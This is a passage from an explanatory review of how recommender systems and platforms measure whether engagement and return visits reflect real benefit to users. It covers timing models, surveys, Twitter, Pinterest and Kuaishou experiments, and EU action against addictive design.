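All the experiments used data that Agarwal and colleagues generated from their own model. They simulated a single user and a catalogue of 1,000 items, with one to six randomly chosen items per visit. The method correctly separated the two effects, and its estimates became more accurate as the number of visits grew.

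The method needed a lot of data, however. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, and a real person who opened an app twenty times a day would take about 140 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike into one "super user" and later refining the result for individuals. Pooling seems unavoidable in practice, but the estimates would then mostly describe a type of user.

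In the same experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested what happens when the two effects fade at similar speeds. They held the decay rate of benefit at 1 and varied that of impulse from 1 to 5. When both were 1, the method still recovered the base rate and the decay rates reasonably well, but its estimates of what the user found moreish and what benefited them were badly wrong, because effects that last equally long look alike in the visit times. The error in these estimates fell as the gap between the decay rates widened, and levelled off when the rate for impulse reached about 4.

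The researchers then compared ranking items by the estimated benefit list with ranking them by the sum of the benefit and moreishness lists, a stand-in for engagement. Ranking by benefit reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement did well when the user's moreish tastes matched what was good for them, but yielded about half as much utility when the two conflicted even slightly. It also did badly when few items in the catalogue were beneficial. These results show what a company would gain if the model were true.

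### Why more visits can be the wrong objective

Even within their own model, Agarwal and colleagues warn against carelessly maximising the number of daily active users. A company could maximise that number by making sessions so engaging that impulse alone brought people back. If the recipe site switched to content with an impulsive effect of 0.45 and a beneficial effect of 0.1, its long-run rate would rise from 0.6 visits a day to 0.3/0.45, or about 0.67, but the modelled benefit of each visit would fall by three quarters.

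A recommender could also maximise a user's total benefit over time, which depends on both the benefit per visit and the number of visits. This can favour an item that is good and moreish over one that is slightly better but much less moreish. For example, content with a moreish effect of 0.1 and a beneficial effect of 0.45 brings 0.67 visits a day and a total benefit of 0.3. Content with both effects at 0.4 brings 1.5 visits a day and a total benefit of 0.6. Another option is to alternate between beneficial sessions and moreish ones.

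This reasoning is less convincing than the warning about daily users, because this model, unlike the session model, doesn't account for the value of the user's time. In this model, one visit can do less good than another, but no visit can do harm. A company that maximised total benefit in this sense would have a reason to add moreishness to everything worthwhile.

### What real return times look like

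The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their model in a real setting. Some data on real return visits fits the idea that impulsive returns come quickly. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,590 TikTok users about signs of addiction such as withdrawal and relapse, and obtained viewing histories from 107 of them. Sessions averaged about eight to nine minutes in every group, but users whose answers suggested a moderate or high likelihood of addiction returned every four to five hours on average, compared with every nine hours for the others.

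If TikTok had treated frequent returns as a sign of benefit, it would have concluded that the people with the most signs of addiction were among those it served best. It would also have struggled to identify them from their usage. A classifier that Yang and colleagues trained to recognise users who were highly likely to be addicted missed more than half of them. The classifier used each person's averages, so the full pattern of return times might do better.

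Some returns are so quick that they barely count as new visits. In an experiment with prompts to stop endless scrolling, *Can't Stop* (2026) found that people resumed within five minutes 12.5% to 14.4% of the time, depending on the type of prompt.

Yet a quick return can also be purposeful. A cook might reopen a recipe after ten minutes to check the oven temperature. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tracked how often users of Pinterest, where people save pictures and ideas for later, went back to something they had saved, and describes such returns as arguably a sign of satisfaction. About 15% of users saw the item again on the same day, 20% on the next day and 9% on the ninth day. Many of these returns would fall within the period when, according to the timing model, impulse is strongest.

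Another Pinterest study, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, and interpreted this as a step towards lasting retention. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a very quick return after a long session could equally be a sign of impulse. The finding is also only a correlation, and keen users may have both longer sessions and shorter breaks.

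### Habits, bad visits and personalised feeds

A slow-fading effect is just as hard to interpret, because habits can last a long time. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep visiting regardless of what they get from it. Economists model addiction as a stock that builds up with use and makes further use more attractive:

next period's stock = (1 − δ) × this period's stock + this period's use

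Here δ is the share of the stock that wears off in each period. If 5% wears off each day, about half is left after two weeks without use. A habit like this would fade far more slowly than the impulsive effect in the simulations, so the timing model would count it as benefit. Suppose habit made up 0.3 of the recipe site's slow-fading effect of 0.4, and benefit the remaining 0.1. If habit faded at the same speed as benefit, the visit times would be unchanged, and the model's estimate of the site's benefit would be four times the true value.

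*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides experimental evidence for such habits. Temporary incentives to use social media less had persistent effects. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a stock model to the logs of short-video apps and found that time already spent watching increased the appeal of the next video. This effect lasted about five minutes in one dataset and about seven in another before fatigue set in. The study looked only within sessions, so it provides little evidence about habits that last from one day to the next. It also measured utility as the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched, so it cannot show whether the viewing benefited anyone.

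The return model also cannot represent a visit that makes someone less likely to come back. Neither effect can be negative, so the rate of visiting never falls below μ, and a user whose last ten visits were all disappointing still comes back at the base rate. An earlier model, in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), avoids this. Its rate rises when the content is useful enough and falls when it isn't, so a service with consistently poor recommendations eventually loses the user. Long periods of use also reduce the user's interest. But the model treats ratings as utility and can't distinguish impulse from benefit.

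Personalised services also break the condition that what the user sees must not depend on their past visits. X's feed, for example, drops posts that the user has already seen. Someone who has been away for a week can get the best posts of the week, while someone who left an hour ago gets whatever has appeared since. Good content then tends to follow long absences because of how the feed works, and anyone applying the model may mistake this for something about the user. The condition still allows a company to tailor content to a user's tastes, as long as the selection doesn't depend on when they visit.

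Using the method creates a similar problem. Once a company ranks items by its estimates of benefit, the feed depends on the past visit times used to make those estimates. The company could reduce this problem by keeping its ranking rule fixed while it collects each new round of data, or by choosing some items at random, as in the simulations. Random items would probably make the feed worse for a while.

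Daily routines also make return visits harder to interpret. A person who reads the news at breakfast and before bed will leave regular gaps between visits whatever the news was like. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate vary with the time of day, which should help with routines that many people share.

### Whether benefit brings people back

Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They still expect the method to point in the right direction on average, because they see evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated. They cite two studies for this, but neither study measured both utility and long-term retention.

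*The Netflix Recommender System*, by Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), reports that viewing time is strongly correlated with retention, but this doesn't show that members benefit. The paper also argues that because members pay a monthly fee and can easily cancel, a change that raises revenue should also raise the value they get. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and many cancellations are not judgements about value. Netflix lost a low single-digit percentage of subscribers each month, and much of this loss was due to failed payments.

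Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also describe how hard it is to judge recommendations by looking at them. For people who had watched *House of Cards*, one list of similar titles looked more relevant and included the original British series, but another list did better in an A/B test that measured viewing and cancellations. When one of them compared two rankings made for his own account, he couldn't tell which offered him better choices. If even he couldn't tell, a member who stays subscribed may not know whether a different ranking would have served them better.

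The other citation is an experiment on political outrage in the news by Ashley Muddiman and Joshua Scacco of the University of Texas at Austin. According to News Co/Lab's *Outrageous clickbait content can deter long term engagement, study finds* (2019), 1,535 people read headlines and articles from a fictional news outlet. Those who saw an outrage headline reported slightly less desire to engage (2.59 out of 5, compared with 2.75) and slightly less trust. The experiment measured what people said they would like to do, and couldn't test whether they became regular readers because the outlet was fictional.

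The outrage articles may not have been worse for their readers. The Irish Times' *Study finds clickbait content not so click-worthy* reported that people were a little more likely to remember facts from them. For someone who reads the news to stay informed, these articles may have been slightly more useful, even though readers trusted them less.

### When a return is good evidence

The more likely users are to return after a helpful visit than after an unhelpful one, the stronger the evidence a return provides that the visit helped. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a visit helped the user. If 80% of the people it helps come back within a week, and only 20% of the others do, a return raises that probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If habit and notifications instead bring back 70% of the people it didn't help, a return raises it only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%.

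A return is good evidence of benefit when people who were helped have a reason to come back and people who weren't tend to stay away. This requires a recurring need, a deliberate and unprompted choice, real alternatives, and a user who can judge the result. The timing model addresses only one way this can fail, by trying to filter out returns made on a short-lived impulse.

When users have no recurring need, a return can even be evidence against benefit. Suppose that 10% of people who have found a partner open a dating site the following week, compared with 60% of those who are still looking. If the company again starts with a 50% probability that the site worked, a return lowers it to 14%. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) nonetheless makes retention the main objective of a matching system for such sites, partly because unpopular users leave when they get too few matches.

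Prompts can produce returns that have nothing to do with the last visit. If an app sends every user a notification a day after they close it, some will tap on it out of curiosity. In the timing model, a return after a day looks like a sign of benefit, so the company could mistake the effect of its notifications for evidence that its content helped people. A user who returns unprompted to cook a recipe they saved last week provides much better evidence.

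A return visit also signals benefit only if the user has real alternatives. A parent may open a school's app every morning, however badly it works, because the school posts its notices nowhere else. Social networks have a milder version of this problem, and *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models users who choose the larger network over the better one.

Finally, users can return for more of something that never helped them. Suppose a shop recommends a useless cold remedy. The customer takes it, gets better within a week, as they would have anyway, and orders it again the next winter. They have a recurring need, they came back unprompted and they could have gone to another shop. The return is good evidence that they were satisfied, but they cannot know what would have happened without the remedy.

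Tools for finding research papers come closer to meeting all four conditions. Researchers need papers repeatedly, can use other search engines, and can usually tell whether a paper answers their question. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined records from one such tool, Asta. First-time users who gave a thumbs up were likely to return, and those who took no action were the least likely. Among people who had made at least one query, clicking on a link predicted a return at least as well as a thumbs up did, while selecting another page, which suggests frustration, was associated with not returning. Satisfaction and retention are therefore correlated here, but this doesn't prove that good answers caused the returns, because keener users may be more likely both to rate an answer and to come back.

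## How the gap is detected: usage records, surveys and internal documents

Models can show how engagement and benefit to users might diverge, but not how much they diverge on a real service. To find out, researchers look for patterns in usage records, survey users, or read what companies write about their own aims. A company can combine all of this evidence, but outsiders usually have only part of it.

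### Anchoring on one clear signal

Most of the behaviour recorded in a log is ambiguous. To address this, Milli and colleagues built a model for Twitter in which they fixed the meaning of one action, pressing "See less often", and used it to infer the meaning of the others. They applied the model to three days of data on notifications that recommend posts.

Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of people who open a notification they don't value press the button, and that nobody who values one does. Suppose also that only 1% of people who open a notification and then linger on the post press it. If lingering doesn't affect whether a dissatisfied person presses the button, then a quarter of those who lingered were dissatisfied, because 1% is a quarter of 4%. The other three quarters valued the notification. The company can repeat the calculation for replies, link clicks and anything else it records.

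The answer depends on the 4% being accurate. Twitter's users could press the button without opening the notification, but they were more likely to press it after opening it, probably because they needed to see the post before judging it. If a company ignored this and used an average of 2% for all dissatisfied people, it would conclude that half of the people who lingered were dissatisfied, twice the true share.

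Milli and colleagues compared versions of their model with and without this link between opening and pressing. Before it takes any behaviour into account, the model gives each notification a 50% chance of being valuable to the user. Staying on a post for more than twelve seconds lowered that chance to 25% in the version without the link but raised it to 95% in the version with it. A reply raised it to 57% without the link and 93% with it. Both versions used the same data and the same anchor, so an anchor is of little use unless the designer also understands what leads people to press it.

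The choice of anchor matters too. Likes are ambiguous because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people also liked posts to bookmark them or to stop a conversation. "See less often" is clearer, though not perfect. The woman in Shirali's example, who loves a singer but wants calm music at work, might press such a button on songs she enjoys, and the model would treat them as songs she doesn't value.

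The researchers also had to estimate how often dissatisfied people open notifications. They assumed that nobody valued the notifications Twitter had sent at random, and that users valued half of those its algorithm had chosen. Neither assumption can be exactly right, so it is safer to treat the percentages as a ranking of signals than as shares of satisfied users. Some of the finer results are plausible. For example, spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened it from the notification (91%), but much weaker evidence if they were already in the app (64%). Milli and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with survey answers, but didn't do so.

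Replies show why that comparison would be useful. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI reported on, compared the values expressed in posts with the values each user had endorsed in a questionnaire. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. For posts that people liked or reposted, the average correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's party. For posts they replied to, it was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans.

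People often reply to a post to argue with it. If they never press "See less often", a model anchored on that button gets no signal that they disliked the post. Some people enjoy an argument, so a post can clash with a reader's values and still be worth their time. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

The effect on a feed could still be large, because the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues found that posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (a correlation of 0.30), while the posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). They suspect that the algorithm learns from people's arguments to show them more posts they will argue with, but say this needs a causal test.

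### Hesitation and tolerance

Other researchers have looked for the gap in clicks that don't lead to anything the user wants. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines *hesitation* as being unsure whether something is interesting and having to spend effort deciding. It defines *tolerance* as being drawn in by curiosity and carrying on even after realising that the content is unwanted. Typical logs record both as clicks, which typical training treats as successes.

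They first ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of those who answered, 94% had at some point hesitated over a recommendation. When asked about spending a long time on something and then realising they weren't interested, 59% said it left them frustrated, annoyed or feeling they had wasted their time, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept doing this to them.

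People may say they would leave and then stay, so Zou and colleagues used records from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, they counted a click as tolerance if the user didn't go on to buy the product or add it to their basket or favourites. On Kuaishou, they counted a view as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of the video than their own average. They followed about 143,000 Taobao users and 26,000 Kuaishou users for two weeks at a time. People who showed more tolerance in the first week were more likely to be less active in the second.

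Part of the Taobao result may be a statistical artefact. The researchers measured both tolerance and activity by counting clicks, and someone who clicks unusually often one week will probably click less the next, whatever they thought of the products. The definitions also include a lot of harmless behaviour. A customer who looks at six kettles and buys one leaves five clicks without a purchase. On Kuaishou, anyone whose viewing time varies at all will watch some videos for less than their own average.

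A live test on a Chinese video service gave stronger evidence. The service had been training its ranking model to treat every click as a success. In the first round, Zou and colleagues relabelled clicks followed by less viewing than usual as failures. In the second, they counted these clicks as successes but gave them less weight the further the viewing fell short. Each round had two groups of 80,000 users and lasted a week per group.

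| How the model treated tolerance | Group | Change in next-day return rate | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As a failure | 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As a weak success | 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As a weak success | 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The return rate rose on 21 of the 28 test days, so the improvement is probably real, although the change on single days ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. A company would have rejected the new labels if it judged them by time spent, but adopted them if it judged them by return visits. The session model of Kleinberg and colleagues would predict these results if the change had shortened the overrun, because people would then have shorter visits and more reason to come back. But Zou and colleagues didn't ask the people in the test whether they were more satisfied, and a week is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

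### Users who try to steer the recommender

Anyone reading a log also has to allow for users who know the recommender is learning from them. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people formed theories of how an algorithm worked, then clicked, liked or hid things to influence what they would see next, even when this didn't match their interest at the time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes people using the same tactic, liking other posts in the hope that unwanted ones will appear less often.

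People have some reason to be careful, since 43% of respondents in the first of Zou and colleagues' surveys complained that incidental actions had seriously affected their recommendations. Someone mildly curious about a celebrity's divorce may decide not to click because they don't want a month of similar stories. The log then understates their interest in the story, and a tactical like has the opposite effect. These accounts show that people steer their recommendations, but not how many of the recorded clicks and likes come from steering.

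Steering also makes a signal less stable. If users learn that the company has started penalising posts they scroll past quickly, some will scroll past their friends' posts more slowly. Signals can also change for other reasons. Milli and colleagues note that watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest once Twitter started playing videos automatically. A company can refit its model as habits change, but this works only if people keep using the anchor in the same way.

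### Asking about individual posts

Surveys can test whether a feed gives people what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension during February 2023. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users saw all these posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter. They also rated the emotions of each post's author and their own and, for political posts, their feelings about the other side.

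The recent posts serve as a baseline because they reflect people's own choices about whom to follow. If a ranked feed contains a lot of anger only because its user follows angry people, the recent posts should contain just as much. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the recent posts did, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading it. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the posts.

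Users did not say they preferred the political posts that the algorithm selected. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the service, which was the company's measure of success.

The researchers who ran the audit had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings seemed likely to bring people back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. A company can apparently tune a feed for return visits without improving its users' mood.

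Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the collected posts by what each user said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but a drawback may be that it showed people more posts that agreed with their existing views. The exercise is a limited preview of a real service because each user had only about twenty posts to re-sort, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. Nobody used the new ranking day to day, so the audit can't show whether people would have come back to it more or less often, though platforms have trained ranking models on survey answers and measured the effect on return visits. The participants were also regular users who followed at least fifty accounts and took paid surveys online, and X has changed its ranking many times since.

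### Ranking a feed by personal values

Answering questions about every post is tedious, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried asking people once about their general values and using a language model to assess the posts. In March 2025, 141 X users filled in a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o then rated posts from each person's own feed by how strongly they expressed each value.

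In each trial, participants saw two lists of twenty posts side by side. One list ranked the posts by how well they expressed one of the participant's most important values, and the other kept X's order. Participants were asked which list better reflected that value, and they chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The success rate was about 90% for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

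This shows that the method works as intended, but not that people prefer the result. Someone who values tradition may correctly identify the list full of it and still find it dull. In a second experiment, 250 people set the values for their feed with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed in 72.6% of trials if they had changed one slider, and in 61.5% if they had changed more. Among the 47 participants who were free to use all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the person's own values. A parent who cares deeply about their family's safety, for example, may not want to read about burglaries.

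The order of posts in these participants' feeds had almost no correlation with X's own order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That may be so, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation of about zero, so the figure shows only that X's ranking is largely unrelated to these values. The negative correlation that Epstein and colleagues found is better evidence of a conflict, but when they repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

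### What goes wrong when people answer

Most users never answer a survey, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose that 60% of a service's users are satisfied, and that 3% of the satisfied users reply to a survey but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. About 82% of the replies will then come from satisfied users. Sending ten times as many invitations would bring in more replies with the same error. A company can correct for differences it knows about, for instance by giving more weight to light users if they rarely reply. It can't easily correct for differences in satisfaction, because satisfaction is what it is trying to measure. A survey of current users also misses people who were so dissatisfied that they left.

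Low response rates cause a second problem if the company wants to rank by the answers. It has clicks for almost every user but survey answers for very few, so it has to predict how everyone else would have answered. Milli and colleagues note in their audit that these answers are much harder to predict and optimise for than engagement.

Wording can affect the results as much as who replies. Zou and colleagues cite research showing that people give superficial answers to questions about abstract states, so they mostly described situations instead. But some of their questions suggested an interpretation. For example, they asked whether clicking on a product and doing nothing further implied a lack of real interest, and 90% agreed. People might have explained the same clicks differently if the question had been open-ended. For hesitation, they asked whether it had *ever* happened, so it is unsurprising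 that 94% said yes.

The Twitter audit's question about posts "like" the one shown is also ambiguous. A reader who says no to a photograph from a war may want less news of the war or the same news without photographs, and a ranking system would need data that distinguishes the two.

Economists have tended to trust people's choices over their statements, partly because people may describe the person they would like to be or try to please the researchers. But someone who asks for more posts about equality and then scrolls past them may sincerely want to be better informed and find it hard at the end of a working day. In that case, their answer is evidence of a goal that their clicks don't show.

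### When to ask

The timing of a survey question affects what users can tell the company. An answer given right after a video is easy to link to that video, which the user still remembers. But the downsides of watching build up over an evening. Someone might honestly give forty videos in a row four stars each and still wish at midnight that they had stopped after ten. The combined ratings would make the evening look excellent despite that regret.

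A user who is asked the next day can judge the whole session, and knows whether the recipe worked or how tired they are. But they will have forgotten most of what they saw, so the company learns that something was wrong but not which items to change. Asking later suits services whose results take time to appear, such as a shoe shop. It is less useful for a feed, because few people could say the next day which posts had made their evening worthwhile.

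Asking people about regret comes closest to measuring utility, because it prompts them to compare what they did with what they could have done instead. But the question is leading, since someone asked whether they wish they had spent less time on an app may feel they should say yes even if they enjoyed themselves. Nor can people regret missing a post that the recommender never showed them, so the question can't detect the loss Besbes and colleagues describe, where fans never discover a niche item they would have loved.

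Answers about regret are also easy to misread. In Zou and colleagues' survey, 59% reported feeling frustrated or that they had wasted their time, but the question was about recommendations that had already disappointed them. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of recommendations people regret, or what share of people often regret them.

A company can reduce many of these problems by asking randomly chosen users of two versions of its service the same question at the same point. If people exaggerate their satisfaction by half a point on both versions, the difference between the versions is still correct. The comparison fails if the version affects who answers, because a version that drives dissatisfied users away will get better results from those who remain.

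### Company documents and official findings

Internal documents can show what a company was trying to increase, which outsiders can only guess at from usage records and surveys. Published code, like X's, is the easiest kind to get, but the weights in a formula don't reveal the company's wider targets, such as how many minutes a day it wants people to spend or how many users it wants to return the next day. Those targets are more likely to be in plans and emails, which companies seldom publish unless a court or regulator makes them.

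If a company's annual plan aimed to raise average use from 50 minutes a day to 55, the plan would show what the company rewarded its staff for, but not whether users wanted the extra five minutes. Records of what managers did when their measures conflicted would be more revealing, for example when a test raised daily visits but lowered satisfaction in surveys. OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025 is a rare published example. Documents from lawsuits need particular care because each side selects the ones that help its case.

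In Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), the researchers Montag and Schull argue that the advertising business model rewards social media companies for maximising engagement. Schull expects that companies would deny designing their products to addict people and say they were designing to "optimise engagement". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how even a well-meaning company can harm its users by misreading them.

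According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a jury in a Californian lawsuit found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms, the first time a US jury had found major social media companies liable on this ground. The damages were $6 million. TikTok settled before the trial. The jury judged whether the companies had taken reasonable care, but did not estimate how many users would rather have spent less time on the platforms.

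The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Two years later it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that "rewarding" people with a constant supply of new content can put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the Commission's depiction of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it. It also points out that it offers tools for limiting screen time.

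In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Meta faces fines of up to $12 billion unless it disables autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. In November the EU also told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

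The studies behind the TikTok finding show how hard it is to infer harm from usage. RTÉ reported that they included a French parliamentary report, in which 8% of 12- to 15-year-olds spent more than five hours on TikTok, and a Danish study that mentioned children as young as eight using it for over two hours a day on average. A senior EU official accused TikTok of disregarding evidence of excessive use. These usage figures, like any measure of session length, combine time people wanted to spend with time they didn't.

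A Polish study cited by the Commission found that TikTok was the platform 13- to 18-year-olds used most after midnight. Late-night use is more telling than a daily total because a teenager watching videos at one in the morning is usually giving up sleep. But the finding only compares platforms, so TikTok could rank first even if very few teenagers were awake.

*Addictive online design* (2026), published on 11 November by the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, reviews the wider evidence. It covers the business model, common design features, the psychology behind them, the risks to wellbeing and the effectiveness of different policies, including gaps in the evidence and points that researchers still dispute. One such dispute is whether "addictive" is the right word. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objected the next day that, as the EU's own research acknowledges,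 social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It added that if a feature counts as addictive because it leads to "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

This is a reasonable objection to the word, but it doesn't show that the problem is imaginary. People can regularly stay on an app longer than they want without having a disorder. The comparison with books is useful, because a good novel can also keep someone up too late, and in both cases the right question is whether the person minds. One difference is that a novel, unlike a feed, doesn't change for each reader based on what kept them up the night before.

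Lawmakers may soon have to define "addictive design". The European Commission has proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). To enforce a ban on features that cause compulsive use, a regulator would need to tell compulsive use from enthusiasm. Usage records alone can't show the difference, so the regulator would probably have to combine them with surveys and the companies' own test results.

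| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Telling patterns, such as clicks that users abandon or returns that rise while time spent falls | Whether users were glad of what they did, and what they would have made of items they never saw | The company, or outsiders whose participants share their data |
| Surveys | Differences between what people do and what they say they want | People who don't reply or have left, and benefits or harms that users can't judge | Anyone, though the company can most easily link answers to behaviour |
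| Internal documents | What the company tried to increase, and what it knew about the effects | Whether users were better or worse off, unless the company measured it | Company staff, courts and regulators, and the public after disclosure |

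## Companies' own experiments on return visits

A company can change its recommender for a random group of users and count how many come back, which outsiders can rarely do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from fifteen platforms, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A few published experiments provide direct evidence on whether people return to what they value. To run them, engineers first had to build recommenders that could learn from return visits or users' survey answers, both of which are hard to learn from.

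### Rewarding the return itself

If someone watches 200 videos one evening and opens the app again the next day, the company has 200 records of viewing but only one of a return, and it can't tell from the log which videos led to the return. Perhaps none did, because most regular users would have returned anyway. If 80% of users return the next day and a better ranking raises this to 80.1%, a standard A/B test needs about 2.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People's interests also change, so what brought them back in spring may not work in autumn.

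Early researchers tackled this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Wu and colleagues proposed using it to bring people back to a service sooner in 2017. Two years later, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, described FeedRec, a system they developed with the Chinese online shop JD.com. FeedRec could combine rewards for clicks and for scrolling further with a reward for returning:

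return reward = β / time until the next visit

Here β is a constant that scales the reward. The reward for a return after six hours is four times that for a return after a day. An untrained system experimenting on real customers would annoy them, so the researchers trained FeedRec on past logs and used a second network to simulate customers' responses.

FeedRec's formula relies on the assumption that satisfied users come back sooner. In the TikTok study by Yang and colleagues, users with signs of addiction came back about twice as quickly as the others, so the formula would have given about twice the reward for each return.

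### Rewarding what predicts a return

Engineers can instead look for something people do during a visit that predicts whether they will come back, and reward that. Such a stand-in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. The company can observe it the same day, and far more often than a lasting change in someone's habits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* explains how Pinterest chose its surrogates and what happened when it used them.

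The Pinterest team studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. For each of them it picked a "pivot day" and asked whether their behaviour on that day predicted a lasting change, meaning at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users made such a change. The team began with 174 measures of behaviour, such as searches, clicks and saved pictures, and combined them into about a thousand candidates. A good candidate had to meet three criteria:

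- It was correlated with later visits, and not only with activity on the same day.
- The company could observe it during the visit or soon afterwards.
- It still helped to predict returns once the team had allowed for related signals.

The results depended on whether the team adjusted for how many pictures each person had seen. Someone who usually clicks on 4 of 100 pictures a day, and one day clicks on 6 of 300, has clicked more than usual but at half the usual rate. Before the adjustment, every type of activity was associated with more visits later. After it, high rates of clicking and of light browsing across many subjects were associated with fewer visits, while saving pictures, following a trail from one picture to related ones and exploring several subjects in depth still predicted more. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on had similarly found on their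 own platforms that actions that take effort or show a clear purpose, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to be more valuable for retention than quick ones.

These signals are far from perfect. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, Pinterest's model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals may also predict returns without causing them. Someone planning a wedding will save dozens of dresses and come back all month, whatever Pinterest recommends.

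The team therefore ran live tests, each on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. In one, it rewarded pictures that led people to download or screenshot other pictures later in the visit. "Successful" sessions, those with at least one action such as a save or a search, rose by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1%. In another test, the team gave more weight to pictures that people engaged with outside their usual interests. Successful sessions rose by 0.1%, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%.

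The team also tried penalising pictures that people opened and left within a second. The overall figures for the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active. Further analysis suggested that half a second was a better limit for these users. With a separate limit for each group, the trend in active users was positive for both.

None of these measures shows whether people were glad they had used Pinterest. An evening spent saving pictures of kitchens one can't afford counts as a successful session, and the company would have to ask users whether it was also a pleasant one.

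### Training on what users say

If people come back to what they value, a recommender that learns from their survey answers should increase return visits. When Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2024, five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Several said that at least one of their models for predicting the answers was correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention. The review found no "clear public evidence" either way. *USM* (2024), by TikTok engineers, describes a survey-based system meant to limit bad experiences that might drive users away.

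Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, has since published figures on how often viewers answer its satisfaction survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets viewers choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears with about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond. The company therefore gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

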